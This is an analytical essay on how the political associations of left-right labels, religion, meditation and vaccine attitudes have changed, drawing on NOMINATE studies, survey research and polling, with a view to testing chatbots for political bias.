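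The main example in Lewis's *Democrats and Republicans are not Polarized on a Left-Right Spectrum* (2025) is the contrast between Trump and Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012. Commentators usually call Romney centre-right and Trump far-right. If both stood on a single left-right line, Trump should have held stronger versions of Romney's views. But Romney wanted to use American power to spread democracy, and to reduce deficits by reforming programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, while Trump called the Iraq War foolish and refused to reform those programmes. Lewis argues that Trump changed what "the right" means rather than moving the party left, since Republicans kept or hardened their positions on other issues. Lewis therefore prefers to describe how each party has changed on each issue.

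A left-right spectrum summarises many issues, so a party can move right overall even if it moves left on some of them. The result depends on how much each issue counts. Suppose a party moves two points right on immigration and two points left on pensions, with left and right on each issue defined as they were at the start. If pensions make up 70% of the scale and immigration 30%, the party has moved left by 0.8 points, because 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8. If the weights are reversed, it has moved right by 0.8 points. Economists have a similar problem when they compare the cost of living in two decades, because people in each decade buy different goods. They can still calculate an index, but they have to say which year's shopping basket they used.

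Another answer is that conservatives who gave up free trade so easily were never true conservatives. Heterodox Academy's essay rejects this on the grounds that no individual can decide what a public word means. It argues that people who call themselves conservatives, and whom journalists and researchers also class as conservatives, are conservatives in the only sense the word has. The essay also cites research by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, who expected people with strong ideologies to behave differently from people with strong party loyalty but found both groups equally ready to shift their views.

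This is a good argument about how the public uses the word, but a researcher can still define a scale by its content, such as support for taxing the rich, and apply it to any year. Lewis's objection is strongest against scales whose content nobody has specified, such as the one in the popular graph.

### How NOMINATE scores legislators

The graph uses NOMINATE, a method that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal devised to place members of Congress on a scale by their recorded votes. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman introduce it in *NOMINATE and American Political History* with an example of three legislators and two votes. Legislator A votes yes both times, B votes yes and then no, and C votes no both times. The line that best fits these votes runs from A through B to C, so on a scale from −1 to 1, A would score close to −1, B about 0 and C close to 1.

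For a real Congress, the method assumes that legislators usually vote for whichever outcome is closer to their own position, with some random error. Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016), in *A House Divided*, give a simplified form of this kind of model:

Pr(legislator i votes yes on bill t) = Pr(αₜ + βₜxᵢ > εᵢₜ).

Here xᵢ is the legislator's position, αₜ and βₜ are two numbers that describe the vote, and εᵢₜ is the random error. A computer looks for the values that make the votes cast most probable. Everson and colleagues compare this to working out the odds of a slot machine. If the machine pays out in 10 of 100 plays, and p is the chance of a payout on each play, the probability of that sequence is p¹⁰(1 − p)⁹⁰. This is highest when p is 0.1, so 0.1 is the best estimate. NOMINATE makes the same kind of estimate for thousands of positions at once. It uses every recorded vote except those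 in which the losing side had less than 2.5%.

The calculation uses only who voted with whom, not what any bill would do. Researchers often call the resulting scale "liberal–conservative" because many of the votes concern matters such as income redistribution, but Clinton, Katznelson and Lapinski (2016) stress in *Where Measures Meet History* that researchers add this interpretation afterwards.

Legislators of different eras don't vote on the same bills, so the method connects eras through members who serve in several Congresses. If B served first with A and later with D, B's position puts A and D on one scale, even if A and D never served together. This requires an assumption about how far B's views moved. One version gives each member a single position for their whole career. The most widely used version, DW-NOMINATE, lets the position change, but only steadily in one direction.

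The three legislators can show what this leaves out. Suppose that all of them serve for decades and vote as follows.

| Vote | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Congress: halve tariffs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier Congress: double the inheritance tax | Yes | No | No |
| Later Congress: double tariffs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later Congress: raise the inheritance tax by one percentage point | Yes | No | No |

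The pattern of votes is the same in both Congresses, so the scores are also the same, at about −1, 0 and 1. But A and B have gone from wanting lower tariffs to wanting higher ones, C has done the reverse, and the dispute over inheritance tax has shrunk to one percentage point. Comparing the two Congresses through their shared members doesn't reveal these changes, because the votes perfectly fit the assumption that nobody moved.

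Caughey and Schickler (2016) describe a related limit of DW-NOMINATE in *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology*. If every legislator moved the same distance to the right and nobody retired, DW-NOMINATE would show no change. If a large bloc moved and the rest stayed put, it would understate the bloc's movement and make the others appear to move.

The choice of bills can also change the scores. Clinton and colleagues simulated a legislature of 100 members, with every Democrat to the left of every Republican, and varied the bills while keeping the members' preferences fixed. When the bills ranged over the whole spectrum, members of different parties sometimes voted together. When the bills were concentrated near the centre, more votes split along party lines and the estimated gap between the parties grew. Congress's agenda may have narrowed in a similar way. In the 1930s it debated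 whether to create Social Security, while more recent debates have concerned the retirement age and the formula for annual increases. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of the growing gap comes from the bills and how much from the legislators.

### Two tests against history

The 1920s are a hard case for NOMINATE because the main ideological dispute divided both parties. Progressives in each party wanted tighter regulation of railways, a constitutional amendment on child labour and higher inheritance taxes, and they opposed tax cuts for the wealthy. Conservatives in each party disagreed. Caughey and Schickler built a separate scale from 75 votes that the Conference for Progressive Political Action had used to judge legislators, then checked how well NOMINATE scores predicted positions on it. The scores accounted for 69% of the variation among Republicans but only 36% among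 Democrats.

John Nance Garner, a Texas Democrat who later became vice president, illustrates the mismatch. He had backed Republican treasury secretary Andrew Mellon's 1921 tax plan and stood well to the right of progressive Democrats on taxation. But DW-NOMINATE places him near the party's far left in the mid-1920s, further left than Adolph Sabath, a well-known Chicago liberal. A likely explanation is that the scale mostly measured party loyalty. Poole and Rosenthal themselves say its main dimension can be thought of as running from strong loyalty to one party to strong loyalty to the other.

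Movement on the scale in this period is also hard to interpret. Chatfield and colleagues find that the average Republican moved left between the 1920s and the mid-1930s, while southern Democrats in the House moved from the far left of their party to the right of northern Democrats. They trace the start of this convergence partly to coalitions on farm policy and tariffs. One bill would have had the government buy surplus crops and sell them abroad. Southern Democrats showed little interest until cotton prices collapsed in 1926. They then helped Midwestern Republicans pass the bill in 1927 and 1928, but President Coolidge vetoed it both times. A southern Democrat who joined that coalition because cotton prices had fallen might move towards the centre of the scale without changing his political philosophy.

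Bateman and colleagues tested comparisons over a longer period by using modern legislators' scores to predict how they would have voted on old bills. The results were implausible. Based on their scores, modern Democrats would have opposed federal anti-lynching legislation in 1922 and supported an 1877 proposal to stop the army from keeping the peace at polling places, where it had protected Black voters. The civil rights leader John Lewis would have been less likely to support using the army to protect those voters than Alexander Stephens, the former vice president of the Confederacy.

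Bateman and colleagues then used the content of bills to connect votes on related policies, such as the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and its later renewals. On this measure, the parties are much closer together on civil rights than they were after the Civil War, and the whole debate has moved in a liberal direction. In the early twentieth century, many southern Democrats wanted to repeal the constitutional amendment that gave Black men the vote. In 2006, the Senate renewed the Voting Rights Act 98 to 0. A claim about movement over a century can therefore make sense if it concerns one issue and someone has checked what the bills contained. This is compatible with Lewis's argument, which is about claims concerning whole ideologies.

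NOMINATE also has a second dimension, for disputes within the parties, and its content has changed too. According to *House and Senate Means 1879* (2016), from Voteview, the project that publishes the scores, this dimension once captured conflict over civil rights, then picked up social issues such as abortion and gun control from the early 1970s, and had become insignificant by 2016.

### What voters mean by left and right

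In many surveys, people place themselves on a left-right scale and give their views on particular issues. Researchers can then see which views best predict where people place themselves, and whether the best predictors change over time.

The meanings of "left" and "right" changed in the Netherlands. De Vries, Hakhverdian and Lancee (2013), in *The Dynamics of Voters' Left/Right Identification*, used surveys from 1980 to 2006 and found that people's attitudes to immigrants came to determine where they placed themselves on the left-right scale more strongly than their attitudes to redistribution did. They attribute this to politicians who campaigned on immigration.

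Tasker (2025), in *The Changing Meaning of Left-Right in UK Politics*, found a similar shift in Britain over a shorter period, using 14 surveys of nearly 87,000 people between 2014 and 2024. Five statements measured economic values, including one that the government should redistribute income to the less well off. Another five measured cultural values, including one that young people lack respect for traditional British values. Tasker gave each set of values a range of 1, so that their effects on an 11-point scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) are comparable. Over the whole decade, the relationship was

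placement ≈ 5.01 + 5.12 × economic values + 5.06 × cultural values.

Averaged across the elections, someone who went from the most left-wing to the most right-wing answers on economics, with the same cultural values, would be expected to move about five points to the right. Cultural values had almost the same effect. Economic values were the better predictor of left-right placement in 2015 and 2017. The two were equal in 2019, which is unsurprising because that election was largely about Brexit, and Brexit divided people by cultural values. By 2024 cultural values were the better predictor, even though the main issue was the cost of living.

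As Tasker notes, a person could therefore move from left to right without changing any opinion. For example, someone might have economic values 0.4 to the left and cultural values 0.4 to the right. If, in round numbers, the economic effect is 6 and the cultural effect is 5, the person's placement is 5 − 2.4 + 2 = 4.6, slightly left of centre. If the two effects are swapped, it becomes 5.4, slightly right of centre. The person's score on a quiz that gave fixed weights to economic and cultural questions would not change.

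Voters may also differ in how they use the scale at any one time. In Tasker's data, economic values distinguish moderate from extreme positions on the left, and cultural values do so on the right. People who placed themselves at 10, the furthest right, were on average less right-wing on economics than people at 7 to 9. Part of the reason seems to be that people on the left more often named economic issues as the country's most important, and people on the right cultural ones. In a separate experiment, Tasker found that asking people about cultural issues just before they placed themselves shifted their placement towards their cultural values, but asking about economic issues had no such effect.

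Voters appear to judge parties in a similar way. *The changing meaning of left and right* (2019) examined the Alternative for Germany, which began as a party opposed to the euro and later turned to immigration. Where voters placed the party from left to right depended more on its position on an issue when the party talked about that issue a lot and when the voters cared about it.

These changes in weight support the claim that the meaning of left and right changes, but in a milder form than the tariff reversal does. Opposition to immigration didn't move from the left to the right in these surveys.

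### The case for a stable core

The words "left" and "right" come from the French Revolution, when supporters of the monarchy sat on the right of the National Assembly and revolutionaries on the left. Hardly anyone now uses them to describe views about monarchy, but many political scientists have held that the disputes then and now are both about how equal people should be. On this view, the issues change, but the left remains the side that wants more equality, whether in legal status, income or political power.

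The evidence on redistribution fits this view fairly well. The American progressives of the 1920s wanted higher inheritance taxes and opposed tax cuts for the rich, views that would still count as left-wing a century later. Tasker cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's work on data from 1984, which found that economic views predicted left-right placement better than newer concerns such as the environment, both for voters and for political elites. In Britain, the effect of economic values weakened after 2014 but never changed direction, and supporters of redistribution were still more likely to place themselves on the left in 2024. The British left also became more consistent after 2019, as people who placed themselves there moved left on economics and became more liberal on culture.

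Caughey and Schickler's criticism of NOMINATE also relies to some extent on a stable core of meaning. They can say that the scores misplace Garner only because their standard of left and right does not come from party votes. That standard, which includes taxes on the wealthy, is familiar today. If left and right meant only the current positions of the parties, placing a loyal Democrat at the left end of the scale would not be a mistake.

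However, a stable core can keep its direction while revealing less and less about any given person, as economic values did on the British right. It also doesn't determine which side a new issue belongs to. Supporters of tariffs can appeal to equality by arguing that tariffs protect low-paid workers, and opponents by arguing that they raise prices for the poor. And if researchers define equality broadly enough to cover every dispute since 1789, they can probably fit any later realignment into it, which makes the theory hard to test.

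McCarty (2016), in *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts many of the criticisms of NOMINATE but thinks that critics overstate their practical importance, and that using the scores correctly answers almost all of them. McCarty also denies that the scores measure only party loyalty, because they explain differences in how Republicans voted on a Republican administration's proposals. Caughey and Schickler's alternative method allows legislators' positions to change more abruptly, which suits southern Democrats during the New Deal better, but they acknowledge that it would also miss a shift by the whole of Congress.

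The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. McCarty had written in 2011 that being liberal in 1939 was different from being liberal in 1959 or 2009, and that people should interpret scores relative to the debates of each era. Ranking two senators who vote on the same bills in the same year avoids the problems of comparing across time. Congresses a few years apart share most of their members and many issues, so the assumptions used to compare them are usually reasonable. Those assumptions are not reasonable for comparing 1877 with 2011, at least on civil rights.

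It is harder to say how short a span has to be, because that depends on events as well as on the number of years. Between the 2017 and 2019 elections, British voters went from relying more on economic values to relying equally on both. Rozado took each party's typical phrases from speeches given from 2010 to 2022, a period in which the Republicans nominated both Romney and Trump.

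## How have religion and secular spirituality changed their political associations?

Churchgoing Americans now mostly vote Republican. As late as the 1970s, though, a voter's religiosity was essentially unrelated to which party they preferred, according to *The Perils of Politicized Religion* (Campbell, 2020). A language model that speaks warmly of prayer could therefore sound partisan to some people today, but the same words would not have suggested a party in 1970.

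### Religious movements on the left

Around 1900, some of the best-known religious campaigners in the United States were on the left. The Social Gospel was a Protestant movement whose followers thought Christians had to reform society as well as save individuals. Its leading writer, Walter Rauschenbusch, had been a Baptist pastor in a poor district of New York. The movement campaigned against child labour and for shorter working hours. Some theological conservatives also supported left-wing causes. William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896, 1900 and 1908, attacked the power of banks and railways and later campaigned against the teaching of evolution.

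The civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s also relied heavily on churches. Martin Luther King Jr. was a Baptist minister, and Black churches supplied meeting places, money and volunteers. Campbell counts this movement and abolition among religious leaders' finest moments in politics, but adds that others stayed silent or took the wrong side.

Jerry Falwell, a white Baptist pastor in Virginia, criticised the ministers who marched for civil rights, arguing in a 1965 sermon that preachers should save souls and stay out of politics. In 1979 he helped found the Moral Majority, which mobilised conservative Christians as voters. Bartels and Cramer (2018), in *Religion and Political Change*, quote an account in which right-wing strategists recruited Falwell to draw social traditionalists away from the Democrats with issues such as abortion.

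### The Southern Baptists and abortion

In the early 1970s abortion did not yet divide Christians in the way those strategists needed. Christianity Today's *Rebirth of Opposition?*, written before the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), reported that the issue did not set theological liberals against conservatives. Many evangelicals, Protestants who stress conversion and the authority of the Bible, saw opposition to abortion as a Catholic cause, according to The Conversation's *The history of Southern Baptists shows they have not always opposed abortion* (2022).

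The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and delegates to its annual meetings have voted on abortion many times. Johnston's Archive's *Southern Baptist Convention Resolutions on Abortion* reprints the early resolutions.

| Year | What the delegates voted for |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Laws that would allow abortion after rape or incest, for severe fetal deformity, or where the mother's physical, mental or emotional health was likely to suffer |
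| 1974 | The 1971 position again |
| 1976 | Rejection of abortion as birth control, but also a limited role for government |
| 1980 | A law or constitutional amendment to ban abortion except to save the mother's life |
| 2003 | A renunciation of the convention's earlier support for abortion rights |
| 2021 | The abolition of abortion without exceptions |

The Southern Baptist Convention's 1974 *Resolution On Abortion And Sanctity Of Human Life* described its position as a middle ground between two extremes, "abortion on demand" and the view that all abortion is murder. The Convention's 2021 resolution *On Abolishing Abortion* adopted the second view. Anyone who used the denomination's 1974 idea of the middle as a reference point would have needed a new one as early as 1980.

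Southern Baptist Convention delegates later disowned the convention's first resolutions on abortion. In *On Thirty Years Of Roe V. Wade* (2003), they traced the convention's opposition to abortion to a "landmark" 1982 resolution, although delegates had already voted for a near-total ban in 1980.

A conservative faction began to take control of the denomination in 1979, so the 1980 delegates may have been different people from the 1974 delegates, rather than the same people with new opinions. Resolutions also don't show what every member thinks. In a 2014 survey that The Conversation cites, only two-thirds of Southern Baptists wanted abortion to be illegal in most or all cases.

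This was a reversal for the denomination, but for the country as a whole it was more like a change in the issue's status, because a dispute within both parties became a dispute between them.

### The gap between frequent and rare churchgoers

Political scientists call the difference in voting between religious and less religious Americans the "God gap". According to Gallup's *Church Attendance and Party Identification* (2005), in both 1992 and 1996 Bill Clinton did better than his opponents among people who seldom or never attended church. In 2000, people who went weekly or almost weekly preferred George W. Bush to Al Gore by 54% to 37%.

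Later polls allow a more direct comparison. The 2004 and 2008 figures below come from *God Gap* (Heimlich, 2008), the 2016 figures from exit polls, and the 2022 figures from The Christian Post's *5 takeaways from exit polling of the 2022 midterms*.

| Election | Democratic vote, weekly attenders | Democratic vote, never attend | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, president | 39% | 62% | 23 |
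| 2008, president | 43% | 67% | 24 |
| 2016, president | 40% | 62% | 22 |
| 2022, House of Representatives | about 33% | 66% | about 33 |

The gap was stable for at least twelve years and may then have widened, though midterm and presidential elections attract different voters. In 2024, 64% of voters who attended religious services at least monthly chose Donald Trump, up from 59% in 2020, while 70% of voters with no religious affiliation chose Kamala Harris (Deseret News, 2025, citing Pew Research Center data).

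The gap in church attendance between Republicans and Democrats is less certain before the 1980s. In 2004 Gallup found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats went to services at least weekly, and said such proportions had been fairly consistent over nearly seven decades of its polls. That is hard to reconcile with Campbell's statement that religiosity and party were unconnected as late as the 1970s. Bartels and Cramer give Campbell some support, because they find that Republican gains in the 1980s and 1990s were associated with church attendance. This pattern would not have appeared if churchgoers had always been more Republican by the same margin.

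The gap is mostly among white voters. In Gallup's interviews from 2004, 51% of white Americans who attended religious services weekly were Republicans and 24% were Democrats, while 65% of Black Americans who attended weekly were Democrats and 9% were Republicans. Axios' *The God gap* (2024) describes a survey in which white weekly attenders supported Trump over Harris by 76% to 21%. The Miami Herald reports that in the same survey, 85% of Black weekly attenders supported Harris, compared with 76% of Black voters who seldom or never attended.

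This exception is weakening. Non-white evangelicals favoured the Democrats by 30 points in 2012 and 18 in 2020, but split 49% to 48% in 2024, according to *2024 Election* (2026), a report from Washington University in St. Louis.

Some religious groups changed how they voted in the November 2026 midterm elections, and others did not. *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami* (Mesa, 2026) cites a Fox News poll in which white evangelicals voted for Republican House candidates by 82% to 16%. Among voters with no religion, 78% voted for Democrats, up from the 68% who had chosen Harris. Catholics, who had supported Trump by 55% to 44%, split almost evenly. Ryan Burge, a political scientist who studies religious statistics, says in The Christian Century's *Catholics and ‘nones’ played key role in Democrats’ historic victory* that the election was mainly about the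 economy. If so, the Catholic shift is weak evidence of a change in the politics of Catholicism.

Both parties' voters have also become less observant. Burge, in *White Republicans, Democratic “Nones”*, calculates that the share of Republican voters who attended services less than once a year or never rose from 29% in 2008 to 42% in 2024. Among Democratic voters, it rose from half to about two-thirds. A tester who treated the typical voter's religious habits as the middle would have to move that middle towards irreligion, even though the gap between the parties grew only slightly, from 21 points to about 25.

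### Does belief shape party, or party shape belief?

The usual explanation for the gap is that people chose a party to match their religious beliefs. On this account, religious voters objected to legal abortion and later to same-sex marriage, Republican politicians took up both causes, and those voters moved to the party.

Bartels and Cramer tested part of this account with a survey of 1,669 people who were high-school seniors in 1965. Interviewers questioned them that year and went back to them in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and 935 took part all four times. By 1973, six years before the Moral Majority was founded, faith in the Bible had significantly weakened people's loyalty to the Democratic Party. Bartels and Cramer connect this with reactions to the social upheavals of the 1960s.

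The Republican gains of the 1980s and 1990s were associated with going to church rather than with traditional beliefs. Bartels and Cramer think people were bringing their religious and party identities into line, and that views on abortion and gay rights mattered less. The five people they interviewed again at length described churchgoing as a social choice that depended largely on their spouses. Five people are too few to establish this, and the original survey missed the quarter or so of that generation who had left school early.

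Politics can also change people's religion. Hout and Fischer (2014), in *Explaining Why More Americans Have No Religious Preference*, found that the share of American adults with no religious preference rose from 7% to 20% in 25 years. They had earlier found that most people with no preference still held conventional religious beliefs, so loss of faith did not seem to be the cause. They attributed the rise partly to generational differences and partly to politics. Liberals and moderates had come to associate organised religion with conservative politics, so some stopped calling themselves religious. According to The Society Pages, repeated interviews with the same people support this, since those who became more liberal were more likely to drop their religion.

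The political scientist Michele Margolis proposes that politics influences people's religious involvement around the time they start a family. Young adults tend to drift away from religion, and many used to return when they had a family. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Americans' Politics Drives Their Religious Views*, Margolis finds that Republicans and Black Democrats still return but white Democrats do not. A 2019 review in Christianity Today notes that the effect appears mainly among white partisans who have young children and understand politics well, and that it is small or absent among older people, independents and those who know little about politics.

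Campbell and colleagues looked for the same effect in experiments. They asked people about their religion and, about a week later, had them read a news story about two candidates for Congress. They randomly varied whether the Republican, the Democrat, both or neither used religious language, then asked the questions about religion again. When the Republican candidate talked about God, more Democrats reported having no religion. Campbell points out that many people move back and forth between claiming a religion and saying they have none. The news story therefore probably changed what these Democrats called themselves more than what they believed.

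Party loyalty can also alter moral judgments that seem to come from religion. In 2011, 60% of white evangelicals said that an official who behaved immorally in private could not be trusted to act ethically in public. In October 2016, with Trump as the Republican candidate, 20% said this. When Campbell and a colleague varied the question's wording in 2018, 6% of white evangelicals saw a connection between private and public morality if the question mentioned Trump, compared with 27% if it mentioned Bill Clinton.

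There is good evidence that religion and politics influence each other, and the two effects are mutually reinforcing. But if politics partly determines who identifies as religious, the God gap overstates how much faith itself makes people conservative, because some liberal believers no longer call themselves religious.

### A country where religion lost weight

In the Netherlands, repeated surveys between 1980 and 2008 show that secularism became less closely associated with where people placed themselves on the left-right scale. Attitudes to redistribution and civil liberties also became less closely associated with it, while attitudes to immigration became more so. The Christian Democrats, who had governed with parties to their left and to their right, remained an important party for most of those years.

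Between 1980 and 2008, the link between being secular and political views grew stronger in the United States and weaker in the Netherlands. A test that counts secular answers as left-wing would therefore have become more accurate for Americans over that period and less accurate for Dutch people.

### Meditation, yoga and the "spiritual but not religious"

Secular spirituality means practices such as meditation or yoga that people pursue for meaning or wellbeing without committing to a religion. In the late 1960s many Americans associated meditation with the counterculture, which leaned left. In 1979 Jon Kabat-Zinn began teaching a nonreligious version to hospital patients in Massachusetts, and employers and even the armed forces later took up mindfulness training. Yoga also became a common form of exercise, more so among women than men.

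Some conservative Christians objected to yoga and meditation as forms of Hinduism or Buddhism. In 1993 Alabama's board of education banned both from the state's public schools. The state lifted the ban on yoga in 2021 but still forbade chanting. This dispute shows that yoga had political opponents on the religious right, but not that people who practised it were on the left.

There is much less evidence on how people who practice secular spirituality vote than on how churchgoers vote. Surveys seldom ask about meditation and voting together, and "spiritual but not religious" can describe a lapsed Catholic who prays, an atheist who meditates or a person who reads horoscopes. Conservatives are less likely than liberals and moderates to believe in astrology, according to Pew Research Center's *30% of Americans Consult Astrology, Tarot Cards or Fortune Tellers*, but belief in astrology is a poor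 proxy for meditating.

Voters with no religious affiliation are the nearest large group with good data, and they clearly favour the Democrats. But in Burge's figures the group appears to have two quite different parts. Atheists and agnostics made up about a quarter of Harris's voters and 5% of Trump's, while people who described their religion as "nothing in particular" made up roughly 20% and 12%. Since the two candidates received similar numbers of votes, the first group favoured Harris by about five to one and the second by less than two to one. If people who call themselves spiritual resemble the second group more than the first, they lean left only moderately. These figures don't show whether they do, or whether their voting has changed since the 1990s.

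Some people keep the name of a religion without its practice. The atheist biologist Richard Dawkins has called himself a cultural Christian, meaning that he feels at home with Christian hymns, churches and customs. In the United States, the share of Republican voters who never attend services rose from about 10% in 2008 to about 20% in 2024, by Burge's count. Religion News Service reports that the share of self-described evangelicals who never go to church rose from 3% to 10% between 2008 and 2023. It adds that these non-attenders seem somewhat less likely to vote for Trump than evangelicals who attend.

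These figures fit the idea that "Christian" or "evangelical" has become partly a political or cultural name, but they don't measure nonbelief. One man Bartels and Cramer interviewed hardly ever went to church but said he definitely believed in God. It remains unclear how many American atheists identify with Christianity culturally and how they vote.

### The same answer in 1965, 1995 and 2026

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether prayer or meditation can give life meaning, and it replies that many people find meaning in prayer, others find it in meditation, and the user could try either. Such chatbots didn't exist in 1965 or 1995, but a newspaper advice column could have printed the same reply. The table separates what is documented from what is only inferred about how people would have understood the reply.

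| Year | Documented | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Ministers were leading civil rights marches. In the survey of high-school seniors, 85% of those raised Catholic went to church almost every week. | Most readers would have heard the praise of prayer as unpolitical, though opponents of civil rights might have connected it with the marching ministers. Putting meditation on a level with prayer would have sounded odd or irreligious. |
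| 1995 | People who rarely went to church favoured Clinton in the elections before and after. Alabama had banned meditation in its schools. | Some liberals would have heard the praise of prayer as right-coded. Some conservative Christians would have heard the equal treatment of meditation as left-coded. |
| 2026 | In 2023–24, 52% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats prayed daily, according to Zeale. Voters with no religion strongly favoured the Democrats. | Both reactions are still possible, but more people would now take the advice about meditation as a health tip. |

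Even in 2026, many users would probably not hear the answer as political. In surveys that Campbell reports, 54% of Americans said that religious people were an even mix of Republicans and Democrats, and 55% said the same of nonreligious people. The user's own background also matters, since a Black Baptist who votes Democratic has little reason to hear praise of prayer as Republican.

A political test might still score the reply as politically slanted. Rozado's list of typical Republican phrases includes "religious freedom", so if the chatbot added that religious freedom lets everyone choose between the two practices, its language would be closer to Republicans' by that measure, even though the sentence takes neither side.

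Paired prompts avoid that problem. A tester could send the question once from a user who goes to church and once from a user who meditates, and check that the chatbot is equally respectful and helpful to both. That comparison would have worked in 1965 as well as in 2026. But it measures political bias only if churchgoers and meditators belong to opposite political sides. There is strong evidence that white Americans who attend church weekly lean toward one side, but hardly any that people who meditate lean toward the other.

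## How have pseudoscience and health beliefs changed their political associations?

Opposition to school vaccine rules became a sign of a Republican voter within about four years, whereas churchgoing took decades to become one. In 2013, 11% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans told the polling company YouGov that vaccines cause autism, according to Good Authority's *How the GOP became the party of vaccine hesitancy* (2024). Studies covering more than a million children have found no such link, so the claim is pseudoscience, a doctrine that its supporters present as scientific although it has not been scientifically tested or has failed the tests. In July 2021, 11% of Democrats still thought it true that vaccines "have been shown to cause autism", but the Republican figure had risen to 27%. YouGov worded the two questions differently, though the steady Democratic figure suggests that this made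 little difference.

### School vaccine rules since 2016

In the early 2010s the best-known vaccine refusers were affluent liberal parents. Marin County, a rich and heavily Democratic area near San Francisco, became a well-known example after measles spread from Disneyland in the winter of 2014–15. National polls only weakly supported the link between vaccine refusal and liberals. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* (2026) describes vaccine scepticism in those years as either unrelated to party or slightly more common on the cultural left. Liberal neighbourhoods with many refusers are consistent with these national results, because a few neighbourhoods hardly affect the average for a party with tens of millions of voters.

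Polling on the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which every state requires for public school, provides the clearest record of what happened next. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports the results of a question that pollsters have asked four times. It asks people whether healthy children should have to get the vaccine to attend public school because of the risk to others, or whether parents should be able to refuse it even if that creates health risks for others. The table shows the percentage who chose the school requirement, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

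| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 79% | 83% | 4 |
| October 2019 | 79% | 86% | 7 |
| March 2023 | 57% | 85% | 28 |
| October 2025 | 52% | 86% | 34 |

Democrats' views hardly changed, and most of the Republican decline came between the second and third surveys. The parties had agreed, but Republicans then divided almost in half. This is closer to an agreed position becoming contested than to the parties switching sides.

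Gallup has asked a different question since 2001: how important it is for parents to have their children vaccinated. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who answered "extremely" or "very" important fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024, then rose to 72% in October 2026. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), Gallup's own account of the poll, also finds attitudes less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans.

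Walker says that only 27% of Republicans gave one of those two answers in 2026, down from 52% in 2019. That can hardly be right, because the national figure would then have been below 72% even if nearly everyone else had given one of them. The percentages probably cover only "extremely important", which Good Authority reports was the answer of 26% of Republicans in 2024. If so, the share of Republicans giving that answer fell by half between 2019 and 2024 and then stopped falling.

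Before the pandemic, the gap between the parties depended on the question. In 2019, 53% of Republicans and about 70% of Democrats told Gallup that the government should require all parents to have their children vaccinated. That gap of about 17 points was more than twice the gap over school vaccination rules in the same year. Because Gallup asked about the government and all parents, the question probably put off people who accepted vaccination as a condition for entering school but disliked compulsion in general. By 2024, Republican support for a government requirement had fallen to 36%, while Democratic support had not changed.

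### Believing in a vaccine and requiring it

A person can think a vaccine is safe and still oppose making it compulsory. In October 2025, 78% of Republicans said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks, but only 52% supported requiring it for school. At least 26% of Republicans therefore saw a net benefit in the vaccine but did not support the requirement. For them, the dispute is about how much authority parents and the state should have, which is a question of values.

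But the parties also disagree about safety, and the size of the gap depends on the question. Yam and colleagues asked about several beliefs in the same survey.

| Belief, October 2025 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks | 78% | 92% | 14 |
| Childhood vaccines are highly effective against serious illness | 48% | 80% | 32 |
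| Childhood vaccines have had enough safety testing | 35% | 74% | 39 |
| The schedule of childhood vaccines is safe | 32% | 71% | 39 |

The table shows that the disagreement extends beyond mandates, and the share of Republicans who think the MMR vaccine is worth its risks has fallen from 91% in 2016. But the table doesn't show that two-thirds of Republicans believe childhood vaccines are dangerous, because the last three rows include only people who were extremely or very confident. Another 29% of Republicans were somewhat confident about the testing and the schedule, and many of them presumably also think the MMR vaccine is worth its risks.

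Opinion on mandates is just as sensitive to wording. In a survey of parents by KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, 81% supported state laws that require measles and polio vaccines for public school "with some exceptions", including large majorities of Republican parents. Some parents may have agreed because the question mentioned exceptions, but would choose a right to refuse over a requirement if those were the only options.

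KFF polled Americans again in September 2026. CIDRAP's *Poll*, from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 76% of Republican parents and 83% of Democratic parents thought the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh the risks. About 69% of the Republican parents also said children are healthier when doctors space vaccines out over several visits, while 68% of the Democratic parents said there was no strong evidence for this. In August, President Trump had issued an executive order that called for spacing vaccines out and targeting fewer diseases, although federal courts have blocked the changes. Parents in the two parties thus disagreed more about the proposal that a party leader had just taken up. However, most adults had heard little or nothing about the administration's plans, so many of these parents can't have been following the order itself.

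The poll also shows a shift in opinion that had little to do with party. Between 2022 and 2026, confidence that COVID-19 vaccines are safe in pregnancy fell by 17 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, leaving the parties about as far apart as before.

### Did people change their minds or their party?

The Republican figures may have fallen because Republicans turned against vaccine rules, or because people who already opposed the rules joined the party while supporters of the rules left it. Political scientists call the second process sorting. Ordinary polls sample different people each time, so they can't track whether individuals changed their views or their party.

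A panel study can show whether people changed their minds or their party, because it interviews the same people repeatedly. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that interviewed a group of voters in 2016 and again in 2020. The data distinguish people who were Republicans both times but became more sceptical of vaccines from people who were sceptical both times but moved from the Democrats to the Republicans. The researchers also test whether party still predicts a change of view after accounting for people's other characteristics and attitudes. The second round of interviews took place months into the pandemic, so the researchers add the Gallup and Pew series to determine whether the split began before or after COVID-19 arrived.

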